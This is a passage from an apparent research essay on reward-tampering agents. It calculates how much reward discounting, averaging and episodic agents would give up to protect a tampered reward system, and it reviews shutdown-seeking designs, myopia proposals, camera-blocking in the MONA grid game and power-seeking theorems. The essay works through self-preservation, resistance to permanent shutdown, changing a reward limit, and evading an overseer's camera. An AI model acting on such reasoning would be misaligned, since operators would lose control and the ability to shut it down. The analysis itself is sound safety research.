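So the agent should play safe. If the gap means ignorance, however, even the worst continuation pays 1 per step, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The missing probability at step t is 1 − 1/2ᵗ, so it adds

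1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/8 × 7/8 + … = 2/3

With the full sum, the risky policy is now worth more than the safe one, at 4/3, so the agent's choice reverses. Wyeth and Hutter point out only that the risky policy's value rises above 2/3.

Another approach is to ignore the gap and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The risky policy then seems certain to give a reward of 2 at every step, so its value is 2. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports a related error in a learning method that trains agents to reach goals by comparing the futures they observe. When failure ended an episode, the method left out the probability lost to failure, so it overestimated the agent's prospects. Correcting this error helped agents survive and reach their goals in navigation and locomotion tasks.

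Treating the gap as ignorance also reverses the result about death-seeking. If rewards range from −1 to −0.1, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 forever. A cautious agent that can set its own reward to −0.1 would therefore avoid the gap, whereas under Theorem 8 it would choose certain death. Designers who wanted to use a negative range to make an agent accept shutdown would need to know that the agent values being off at 0.

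### The sign of reward in imitation learning

Researchers had already seen the sign of the reward affect how long trained agents kept going. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined methods in which a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. With either formula, the methods implicitly assigned a reward of 0 to everything after an episode ended.

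In a small example, the expert moves from a starting point to a midpoint and then to the goal. A looping route goes to the midpoint, returns to the start and repeats the first move before continuing to the goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives rewards of about 0.3 for moving to the midpoint, 0.477 for reaching the goal and almost nothing for going back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the looping route about 1.06, so the agent learns to loop rather than follow the expert.

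In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step gave the same positive reward whatever the agent did. An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations. Falling ended the episode, so the agent could collect more reward by staying upright. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the positive reward formula failed even with 600 demonstrations. Formulas that gave negative rewards could make agents end episodes early.

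They solved this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. The discriminator could then learn from the expert's behaviour whether ending was desirable, so the value of being off no longer had to be 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) later called the tendency to prolong episodes "survival bias". The problem still affects reward design. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) keep their learned rewards negative so that robots complete a task instead of continuing to collect reward.

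These agents learned to prolong or shorten episodes through trial and error alone. They had not tampered with their rewards, and they didn't need any concept of shutdown.

### Would a negative range be a safeguard?

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that preferred being off would destroy itself once it became capable enough, and its designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden action or level of ability in advance. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut down instead of working.

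In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose that designers could get useful work from an agent whose goal is to be shut down by locking its shutdown button in a safe and offering access in return for completing tasks. If the agent learned to hack the safe, it would switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal is safer than many others because an agent that has shut down can't keep taking precautions. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, might keep counting them or making more in case it had made a mistake.

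The agent could still do harm before it shut down. It might produce disturbing images to make people switch it off, or destroy itself with a bomb that also killed many people. If it regarded all its copies as itself, it might try to destroy them too. It might also learn to value pressing the button more than shutting down, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it without being switched off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that systematically negative rewards might avoid this last problem, but an agent that can tamper with its reward may be able to make them positive.

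The limit on reward could be a single line in the program that cuts off anything above −0.1. If the agent can change that limit to 1, running becomes worth 100 in the standard example, compared with 0 for being off. Suppose an attempt to change the line takes ten steps at −0.1 each, and the agent switches itself off if it fails. The agent loses about 1 in total reward by trying, so a chance of success of just over 1 per cent is enough to justify the attempt. Lowering the limit to −5 would raise the required chance to about 53 per cent, but this would hardly help if the agent could write 1,000 instead of 1.

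However, an agent that judged the future by its current reward range would gain nothing from changing the limit. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to resist losing its goal for a similar reason, though they acknowledge that an AI able to change its goals could lose this one. For an agent that counts the rewards it will actually receive, a negative range is a dependable safeguard only if the agent can't change the limit or can switch itself off before it has a realistic chance to change it.

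## How much protection is worth it to an agent that discounts future reward?

A discounting agent will give up some reward to protect its tampered system, and in the standard example the amount has an exact formula. Let V be the value of the unprotected system, which gives a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 after it fails. The agent receives 1 now. With probability 1 − h the system survives the step, and the agent is then in the same position as before, one step later. So

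V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With a hazard of 0.01, V is 9.17 for γ = 0.9, 50.3 for γ = 0.99 and 91.0 for γ = 0.999. If nothing could fail, V would be 10, 100 and 1,000. The hazard therefore lowers the expected return of the least patient agent by 8 per cent and that of the most patient agent by 91 per cent.

### What the agent can change

V depends on the discount factor γ and the hazard h only through the product s = γ(1 − h). An agent with γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.01 has s = 0.9801 and values its system at 50.3. An agent with γ = 0.9801 and no hazard has the same s and therefore the same V. Only the first agent would benefit from protection, since removing the hazard would nearly double its return.

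Discounting can represent a constant chance that the process ends, but *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that this may be inaccurate if the agent's states or actions affect when the process ends. Protection is such an action. If designers use the discount factor γ to represent breakdowns and leave them out of the agent's model of its environment, the agent will treat them as unavoidable.

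### The longest project the agent will accept

If the agent spends k steps on protection, the system survives them with probability (1 − h)ᵏ. The agent then receives 1 at every step for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) at that point and γᵏ times as much now. The whole plan is worth sᵏ/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers it to leaving the system unprotected if

sᵏ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − s)

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln s is negative, this becomes

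k < ln[(1 − γ)/(1 − s)] / ln s

For γ = 0.99, the limit is 34.2 steps. A 34-step project is worth 50.5, slightly more than the 50.3 the agent already has, while a 35-step project is worth 49.5. The table gives the results for all three agents. Its last column covers a different kind of protection, a guard that removes the hazard at once but takes a fixed share of the reward at every step from then on. The agent accepts the guard if that share is below γh/(1 − s).

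| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Most unrewarded steps accepted | Largest share of reward given up for a permanent guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 216 | 91% |

The agent with γ = 0.999 would start a 216-step project even though the system has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting until the project ends. The limit on project length keeps rising as γ approaches 1.

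As the hazard rises, the longest project the agent will accept first gets longer, then shorter. With γ = 0.99, it accepts at most 8 steps if the hazard is 0.1 per cent, because it has little to gain. It accepts up to 36 if the hazard is 1.7 per cent, but only 20 if the hazard is 10 per cent, because the system would probably fail before the work was done. Whatever the hazard, the accepted length k is less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the effective horizon. This is because −ln s is greater than 1 − s, so k is less than ln[(1 − s)/(1 − γ)]/(1 − s), which is at most 1/(e(1 − γ)).

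These limits also assume that the agent knows the hazard. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that a known, constant hazard makes the chance of survival fall exponentially, while uncertainty about the hazard produces other curves. Suppose the agent thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0. The average is still 0.01, but a system that has lasted a long time probably has a hazard of 0. With γ = 0.99, the agent values the unprotected system at 66.8 instead of 50.3, and the longest project it accepts falls from 34 steps to 21.

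### Protection that costs nothing

A small cut in the hazard raises V at a rate of

γ/(1 − γ(1 − h))²

per unit of hazard. At h = 0.01, this is about 76 for γ = 0.9 and 2,500 for γ = 0.99. Lowering the hazard from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent is therefore worth about 0.08 of one step's reward to the first agent and 2.6 steps' reward to the second.

The rate is positive for every γ above 0. Discounting reduces how much the agent will give up for protection, but the agent still prefers a safer system and always takes protection when it has to give up nothing. Even with γ = 0.5, removing the hazard raises its return from 1.98 to 2. Only an agent with γ = 0, which counts only the current reward, is indifferent. Hibbard (2015) makes a similar point about resources in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. He expects, but doesn't prove, that any agent with a discount factor between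 0 and 1 could predict that more resources would increase its discounted sum.

In Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the agent collected its full reward while it acted on the world, so it gave up no reward by protecting itself. A discounting agent in the same position would take every safe opportunity to protect itself, however small its γ. The table's first row, where the agent accepts no unrewarded steps, would be a misleading description of such an agent.

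### Seconds or days?

How many seconds ahead an agent looks depends on both its discount factor, γ, and how long each step lasts. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish the number of steps from the physical time that passes. If a step lasts δt seconds, the horizon in physical time is about δt/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts ten times per second has a horizon of ten seconds. If its designers make it act fifty times per second without changing γ, its horizon shrinks to two seconds. To keep the horizon at ten seconds, they would have to raise γ to about 0.998.

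The same formula applies to OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each step lasted 0.133 seconds, and a discount factor of 0.9993 gave a horizon of 180 seconds. Even with γ this close to 1, the agent gives most weight to reward in the next few minutes.

So an agent that discounts at 0.99 per second values protection much less than one that discounts at 0.99 per day. Suppose the tampered system has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. The agent that discounts per day would give up 34 days of reward to remove this hazard. For the agent that discounts per second, the chance of failure is about one in nine million per second, and it would give up only about a thousandth of one second's reward for complete protection. It would still accept protection if it lost no reward by doing so, but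 it would hardly ever interrupt its reward to work on it.

### Horizons that grow with age

Under the usual discounted sum, an agent's horizon stays the same however long the agent has been running. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures the horizon by the number of steps that carry all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, whether the agent is new or has run for a million steps.

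Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, studies other sequences of weights. One of them, a close relative of 1/t², gives the reward at step t a weight of

1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1)

These weights sum to 1/t from step t onward and to half as much from step 2t onward. An agent at step t therefore places half of its remaining weight on the next t steps and half on everything later, so its horizon equals its age. Hutter recommends this type of discounting because designers don't have to pick a time scale in advance. He also remarks that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a more extreme sequence, for which the horizon grows faster than any computable function.

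Such an agent becomes more protective as it ages. With these weights and the standard hazard of 0.01, it wouldn't start even a one-step project at its 10th step. It would start any project of up to 30 steps at its 100th step, and any project of up to 217 steps at its 1,000th. These figures are close to those for agents with fixed horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000. An agent that counts its age from the start of its working life and tampers late will already be farsighted when it begins to protect its reward.

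At its 10th step, the ageing agent already plans to build the protection later, and it keeps to that plan. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if it weighs future steps in the same proportions at every age. Weights that depend only on the absolute time step t, such as 1/t², satisfy this condition. If the weights depend only on the delay from the present, only the usual discounting by a constant γ satisfies it.

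People's preferences between rewards often change as the rewards get closer. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but chooses the $100 when day 30 arrives. An agent that discounted in this way could plan to build protection next month and then put it off when the month came, so its operators couldn't infer from its plans how well it would defend itself.

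### Would heavy discounting make an agent safe?

Some people have proposed making agents so impatient that they would never pursue a long plan to take control. A forum post, *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, suggests discounting future reward by 35 per cent per hour during testing. In its example, an AI that wants to make paperclips can steal some resources now and make ten extra paperclips before its testers switch it off, or it can behave well, gain their trust and turn the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips in a week. After a week of discounting, the second option is worth 0.00022 of a paperclip, so the AI steals the resources and reveals its intentions.

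Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that waits until it can tamper safely. Applied to tampering, the proposal is meant to make such an agent less patient. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per hour for its task. It can tamper immediately and receive 1 per hour until its operators catch it and its reward drops to 0 for good, or it can work honestly for a week and then tamper without risk of losing the reward. With γ = 0.999 per hour, it tampers immediately only if it expects to avoid detection for at least about 107 days. With γ = 0.9 per hour, seven hours are enough. The discount doesn't have to be as steep as in the paperclip example, because the reward after a takeover is still only 1 per hour.

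Heavy discounting also prevents useful planning. Hutter notes that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. In a simple example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent choosing between a quick reward and a larger delayed one takes the quick reward whenever γ is below 0.5. On a harder task, OpenAI Five won more often when its developers resumed training with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller as the horizon grew.

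In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) looked for a horizon long enough for the task but too short for tampering. In their grid game, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then get reward for pushing both boxes in. As they lengthened the horizon, the agent went from failing at the task, to doing it properly, to blocking the camera. They also rewarded steps that an overseer would consider useful for the future. When they made this guidance less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well.

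The safe range in this game depends on how many steps it takes to block the camera, and designers might not know the equivalent figure for a real system. Farquhar and colleagues also used a hard cut-off, beyond which rewards didn't count. Discounting instead leaves some weight on every later reward, so it can't remove the motive for protection that sacrifices no reward.

Discounting also does not make an agent accept an imminent shutdown. Suppose the agent uses the proposed discount of 35 per cent per hour, and operators have an even chance of shutting the tampered system down in each hour that it is still running. In steps of one minute, the formula for k gives a limit of 50, so the agent would go without reward for up to 50 minutes to remove this threat. It would ignore a slow threat that justified the same amount of work only over several months, so operators would meet the most resistance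 when they were trying to switch it off.

An agent with a short horizon also doesn't care what happens afterward. One commenter on the forum post notes that a heavily discounting AI would accept a plan that made a few paperclips now and destroyed the universe tomorrow. A tampering agent could likewise choose a quick defence that did great damage the next day. Another commenter notes that such an AI wouldn't mind building a second AI without the steep discount, as long as the new one behaved usefully in its first few minutes. If launching a patient AI as a guard took only a moment, the impatient agent could start a long effort to protect its reward that it would never have carried out itself.

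*Open Problems with Myopia* raises the more speculative possibility that even an agent with γ = 0 might sacrifice reward for its later selves. The agent might reason that its earlier selves thought as it does now, so if it makes the sacrifice, they probably did the same for it. It may therefore expect to be better off as the kind of agent that makes the sacrifice. This reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about choices already made, which the standard calculation doesn't do.

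Even if heavy discounting worked, developers would have a reason to avoid it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it, but it also expects demand for agents that plan further ahead. The forum post proposes its discount only for testing, and a tester who later lengthened the horizon would make the agent willing to sacrifice more for protection.

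## What does an agent that maximises its long-run average reward protect?

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward protects its chance of keeping the tampered system working for ever, and it will go without reward for any finite number of steps to do so. Discounting agents will go longer without reward as γ approaches 1, but each has a limit. The averaging agent has none, because a policy's gain (its long-run average reward per step) stays the same if its rewards change only for a finite time. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe the average as ignoring any return gathered in finite time. For example, an agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step afterwards has an average of 0.999 after a billion steps, and its gain is 1.

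### Which costs count?

In the standard example, the unprotected system eventually fails and the reward is 0 from then on, so the gain is 0. If the agent spends k steps on protection, the system survives that long with probability 0.99ᵏ and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. The expected gain is 0.99ᵏ, which is above 0 for every finite k. It is 0.90 for a ten-step project, 0.37 for 100 steps and about 0.00004 for 1,000 steps. The agent would start even the 1,000-step project, giving up an expected 100 steps of reward for a chance of about 1 in 23,000 that the system survives until the project is finished.

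The agent still has a reason to hurry, because each step of delay lowers its expected gain by 1 per cent. It prefers a ten-step project to a twenty-step one, whose expected gain would be 0.82. But if nothing could fail during construction, both projects would have a gain of 1, and the agent would not care which it chose or whether it waited a million steps before starting.

A permanent loss of reward does lower the gain. A guard that removes the hazard at once but permanently takes a fixed share c of the reward gives a gain of 1 − c. The agent prefers any guard that leaves it some reward to no protection, but it prefers building for ten steps to a guard that takes more than 9.6 per cent. If it can keep the guard during construction and dismiss it afterward, its gain is 1 however long construction takes.

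Repeated maintenance may also leave the agent's gain unchanged, if it becomes rare enough. If the agent works on its defences at one step in ten, its gain falls by 0.1. But if it works only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it loses 1,000 of its first million rewards, and the lost share keeps shrinking towards 0.

### Temporary and permanent losses

The standard example assumes that a failure is permanent. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, explain why this matters for averages. In some environments the agent can always return to where it was, so it can correct any mistake, and the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting point. In others, a decision can leave the agent permanently worse off. One of their examples is a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up.

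Suppose after each failure the agent has a 4 per cent chance per step of regaining control of its reward. Without protection, the system then works 80 per cent of the time, so the gain is 0.8. The agent can also restart a protection project whenever a failure interrupts it. Even a 1,000-step project will eventually succeed, and the gain is then 1 because the failed attempts take up only a finite amount of time.

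Such an agent would accept being switched off for a thousand years if it were certain that someone would restart it with its tampered reward intact. But it would resist a shutdown that might be permanent. So even if it cooperated with temporary shutdowns, operators couldn't conclude that it would let them delete it.

### When the hazard changes over time

The agent may be able to reduce the hazard gradually instead of removing it in one project. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance that the system lasts for ever is

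(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

The average reward is 1 in histories where the system lasts forever and 0 in all others, so this product is also the expected gain. The expected gain is positive only if the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1.

Because 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, the chance of surviving the first n steps is at most e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ), which shrinks to 0 if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some step onward add up to less than 1/2. The system then has more than an even chance of surviving all of those steps, and a positive chance of surviving the finitely many steps before them.

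| Hazard at step t | Sum of all hazards | Chance of still working after a million steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | infinite | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | infinite | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 0.016 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 0.01 at first, halving every 100 steps | 2 | 13% | 0.13 |

The averaging agent ranks systems only by their chance of lasting for ever, so it prefers the last row to the second, even though the system in the second row is more likely to be working at any time in the first 10⁸⁷ steps or so. It would also choose a system that had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting for ever, but would otherwise fail immediately, over one that was certain to work for a billion steps and then fail.

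Cohen expects his argument about gathering more and more energy to hold for an agent that maximises average reward, but such an agent benefits from extra energy only if the energy raises the chance that the system lasts for ever. Halving a constant hazard from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent doubles how long the system lasts on average, but the long-run average reward stays at 0 because the system is still certain to fail eventually.

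### What if nothing can last for ever?

Suppose the system's chance of failing can never fall below one in a trillion per step. The system could last a trillion steps on average, but every policy would have a long-run average reward of 0. An agent that compared policies only by that average would have no reason to prefer a trillion rewarded steps to one, and its choice would depend on how its program broke ties.

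The agent is indifferent only if it is certain of this limit. If it sees even a one-in-a-million chance that it could make its system permanent, its expected gain depends entirely on that possibility. It would follow the plan that works best if permanence is possible, even if that plan would shorten the system's life in the far more likely case that permanence is impossible.

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* that averaging leaves ties between policies because it ignores everything before the long run. A second criterion, bias, can break these ties. A policy's bias is the total by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its gain before it settles down. For example, an agent that has already secured its system could do nothing for 1,000 steps before it went back to collecting a reward of 1 per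 step. Its gain would still be 1, but its bias would be −1,000 instead of 0.

A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. Perfect protection gives a higher gain than any alternative, so bias optimality doesn't limit how long the agent will work on it.

If every policy has a gain of 0, the bias is the expected total reward, which is 1/h for a constant hazard h. The unprotected system in the standard example has an expected total of 100. Suppose that k steps of work would reduce the hazard to 0.001 instead of removing it. The expected total would be 1,000 × 0.99ᵏ, so the agent would accept a project of up to 229 steps. The limit would be 916 steps for reducing the hazard to one in a million, and about 2,291 for one in a trillion. Each further tenfold reduction raises the limit by about another 229 steps.

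Bias doesn't settle every case. With the table's hazard of 0.01/t, the gain is 0 but the expected total reward is infinite. An agent that compared totals therefore couldn't distinguish this system from one that gave the same reward after a thousand wasted steps.

### How patient must a discounting agent be to choose the same way?

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest possible gain, but other policies can reach the same gain without being Blackwell optimal, for example if they waste time at the start.

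Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. In the standard example, the agent builds protection if sᵏ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1/(1 − s), where s = 0.99γ. For a project of k = 100 steps, the two expressions are equal at γ ≈ 0.9965. The table gives the thresholds for three project lengths.

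| Steps needed for protection | Discount factor above which the agent builds | Effective horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.976 | 42 steps |
| 100 | 0.9965 | 288 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.99999957 | 2.3 million steps |

For long projects, the required horizon is close to 100/0.99ᵏ, so it grows exponentially with project length. No fixed discount factor below 1 makes an agent accept every project that an averaging agent would.

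In the standard example, the agent's choice changes only once as γ rises, but Grand-Clément and Petrik show that it can change more than once. In one example, the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or wait one step for a reward of 6 and lose 8 a step later. Waiting is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. A third option gives 8/3 after one step and takes away 16/9 a step later. It equals the immediate reward at γ = 3/4 and is worse at every other γ. The immediate reward is therefore optimal from γ = 1/2 upward, but the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, because an agent might still choose the third option when the two are tied. Grand-Clément and Petrik also construct environments in which the better of two policies changes any chosen number of times. So even if an agent leaves its system unprotected at two discount factors, it might not do so at a value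 between them.

Researchers can bound the threshold without solving the whole problem. The difference between the discounted values of two policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so it is zero at only finitely many values of γ unless the policies always have the same value. The largest of these values below 1 is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Results from number theory limit how close together two different roots can be, and therefore how close the threshold can be to 1.

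The bound that Grand-Clément and Petrik derive this way is very loose. In the standard example with k = 100, which has 102 states, the actual threshold is 0.9965, but their formula guarantees only that a discount factor with about 96,000 nines after the decimal point is high enough. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gets smaller polynomials by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Together with Cauchy's classical bound on roots, this result lowers the discount factor guaranteed to be high enough to one with about 232 nines.

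In some environments, a discounting agent acts like an averaging agent only if its discount factor, γ, is very high. Allamigeon and colleagues give an example in which the agent loses some reward each time it tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 for ever. An attempt succeeds only if several unlikely moves all work, and otherwise the agent returns to the start. If each attempt loses 1 unit of reward and needs three moves that each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the agent succeeds on average once in a thousand tries. A discounting agent makes the attempt only if γ is above about 0.999. With six such moves, the threshold is about 0.999999. An averaging agent keeps trying whatever the loss and the odds, because it will almost certainly succeed in the end. A tampering agent would be in a similar position if it could repeatedly try to take control of its own power supply and survive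 each failure.

### Can averaging make the discount factor irrelevant?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that the discount factor has no effect on how policies rank if one averages their discounted values in a particular way. For each policy, take the discounted value of every state and weight it by the share of time that the policy spends there in the long run. The result is

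average discounted value = gain/(1 − γ)

If the agent starts in a state picked at random with these weights, its probability of being in each state stays the same at every later step. Its expected reward at each step therefore equals the gain, and its expected discounted sum is the gain multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This factor is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest gain also has the highest expected discounted sum, whatever the value of γ.

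The version in which the agent can regain control after a failure gives a simple check. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 9.38 when the system is working and 2.48 when it isn't. The system works 80 per cent of the time, so its average value over time is 0.8 × 9.38 + 0.2 × 2.48 = 8, which equals 0.8/(1 − 0.9).

In the standard example, the agent never returns to the state in which it decides whether to build protection, so the weighting excludes that state and counts only how the system ends up. An unprotected system ends up broken, so its average discounted value is 0 for every γ. But at the moment of decision, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the same system at 50.3.

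Ordinary discounting agents don't behave like averaging agents. Naik and colleagues warn that common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so their choices still depend on γ. For example, an agent that chooses this way with γ = 0.99 refuses a 100-step protection project, even though the project would raise its long-run average reward from 0 to 0.37.

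Naik and colleagues recommend that researchers maximise average reward directly in tasks that have no natural end. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, make a similar case for tasks such as autonomous monitoring and industrial process control. Developers could try to get the same behaviour by raising γ, but learning becomes slower and less stable as γ approaches 1, and the γ they need depends on features of the environment they may not know. These are good reasons to use averages for the intended task, but an ideal averaging agent that tampered with its reward would accept protection projects that a discounting agent would reject as too long.

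### Do most goals favour survival?

Some researchers have argued that agents would avoid shutdown under most goals, whether or not they had tampered with their reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They imagine drawing a reward function at random and working out how well an optimal agent could do from a state s. Their measure, written POWER, is

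POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [best discounted value from s − reward for s]

The formula leaves out the reward for s because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into an average per step and keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2 for every γ, because the agent receives a single random reward for ever. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random rewards. In a third case, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return from there immediately. Its POWER is then

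(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, which considers only the next state. It falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent takes into account that it can't stay in the better state.

As γ approaches 1, moves that the agent can reverse matter less. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards range from 0 to 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Permanent shutdown can still make a large difference, since the agent can't reverse it.

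They also prove that policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid terminal states. "Tend to" refers to a count over every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. If the agent could settle in the terminal state or any of 100 others, and all the rewards were different, it would choose the terminal state only when that state had the highest reward, which happens in one out of every 101 reassignments. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours.

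A tampering agent's reward function is known. The agent receives 1 while the system works and 0 after it fails, so it builds protection to keep receiving 1. Predicting this doesn't require a result about most reward functions. Such a result would also help little with the standard example, where the system can end up either protected or broken. If the rewards for these two outcomes are reassigned in every possible way, half of the assignments favour each outcome.

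The main objection to the count is Thorstad's argument, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that what an agent would do with its values reassigned is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean they were close to being one. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of criminal reassignments without making the person more likely to commit any of them. Similarly, training might make values that favour shutdown far more likely than a simple count suggests.

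Krakovna and Kramar had already offered a partial reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, which counts only the goals consistent with how the agent behaved in training. Suppose the agent faces a shutdown choice in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards there, so swapping them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough to count for more than a single visit to the shutdown state, at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. More states meet this condition as γ rises.

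This answers the complaint that the count ignores training, but it assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad's objection applies to that assumption too, since an agent that learns something general about what people want may carry it into new situations. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency also appears in many ways of making decisions that aren't optimal, as long as changing the agent's goal can readily redirect what it does. Their result still doesn't establish which goals training is likely to produce.

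Thorstad also argues that the claim that an agent would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Averaging partly supports the stronger claim for an agent that has tampered with its reward, because the agent would accept any temporary loss of reward to raise its chance of lasting for ever. Whether it would try to take power from people depends on whether doing so would raise that chance, and a conflict it might lose could lower it.

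Another of Thorstad's objections suggests what might satisfy such an agent. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most agents would choose Dreamland because it offers so many options. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would see that these options were much the same, which would undermine the count. A tampering agent would care only about how likely its reward was to continue in Dreamland, not about the number of options there. If its alternative was a 100-step protection project, it would go to Dreamland as long as it thought the reward had more than a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

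## Does the end of an episode remove the motive for protection?

An agent that adds up its rewards to the fixed last step of an episode has no motive to protect anything after that step, but until then it still benefits from keeping the tampered system working. Protection work uses up some of its limited number of rewarded steps, so unlike an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, it can't benefit from an arbitrarily long protection project.

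### How much protection fits into an episode?

Suppose the episode in the standard example lasts T steps. The unprotected system works for certain at the first step, with probability 0.99 at the second, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(T−1) = (1 − 0.99^T)/0.01

If the agent first spends k steps on protection, at most T − k rewarded steps remain, and the expected total is

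0.99ᵏ(T − k)

The last column of the table shows how much the agent would gain if it could remove the hazard immediately without giving up any reward.

| Episode length, T | Expected total without protection | Most unrewarded steps accepted | Gain from free, immediate protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 21 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 206 | 900.0 |

Discounting agents with effective horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps have limits of 0, 34 and 216 steps, similar to those of episodic agents with as many steps left. But a discounting agent's limit stays the same over time, while an episodic agent's limit falls as the end approaches. In a 1,000-step episode, an episodic agent would accept a project of up to 206 steps at the start, 130 steps with 500 left, 21 steps with 100 left and 1 step with 20 left. With 16 or fewer steps left, it wouldn't give up a single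 step's reward. It would still accept protection that required no loss of reward until the last step, when protection is worthless because the reward arrives before the system can fail.

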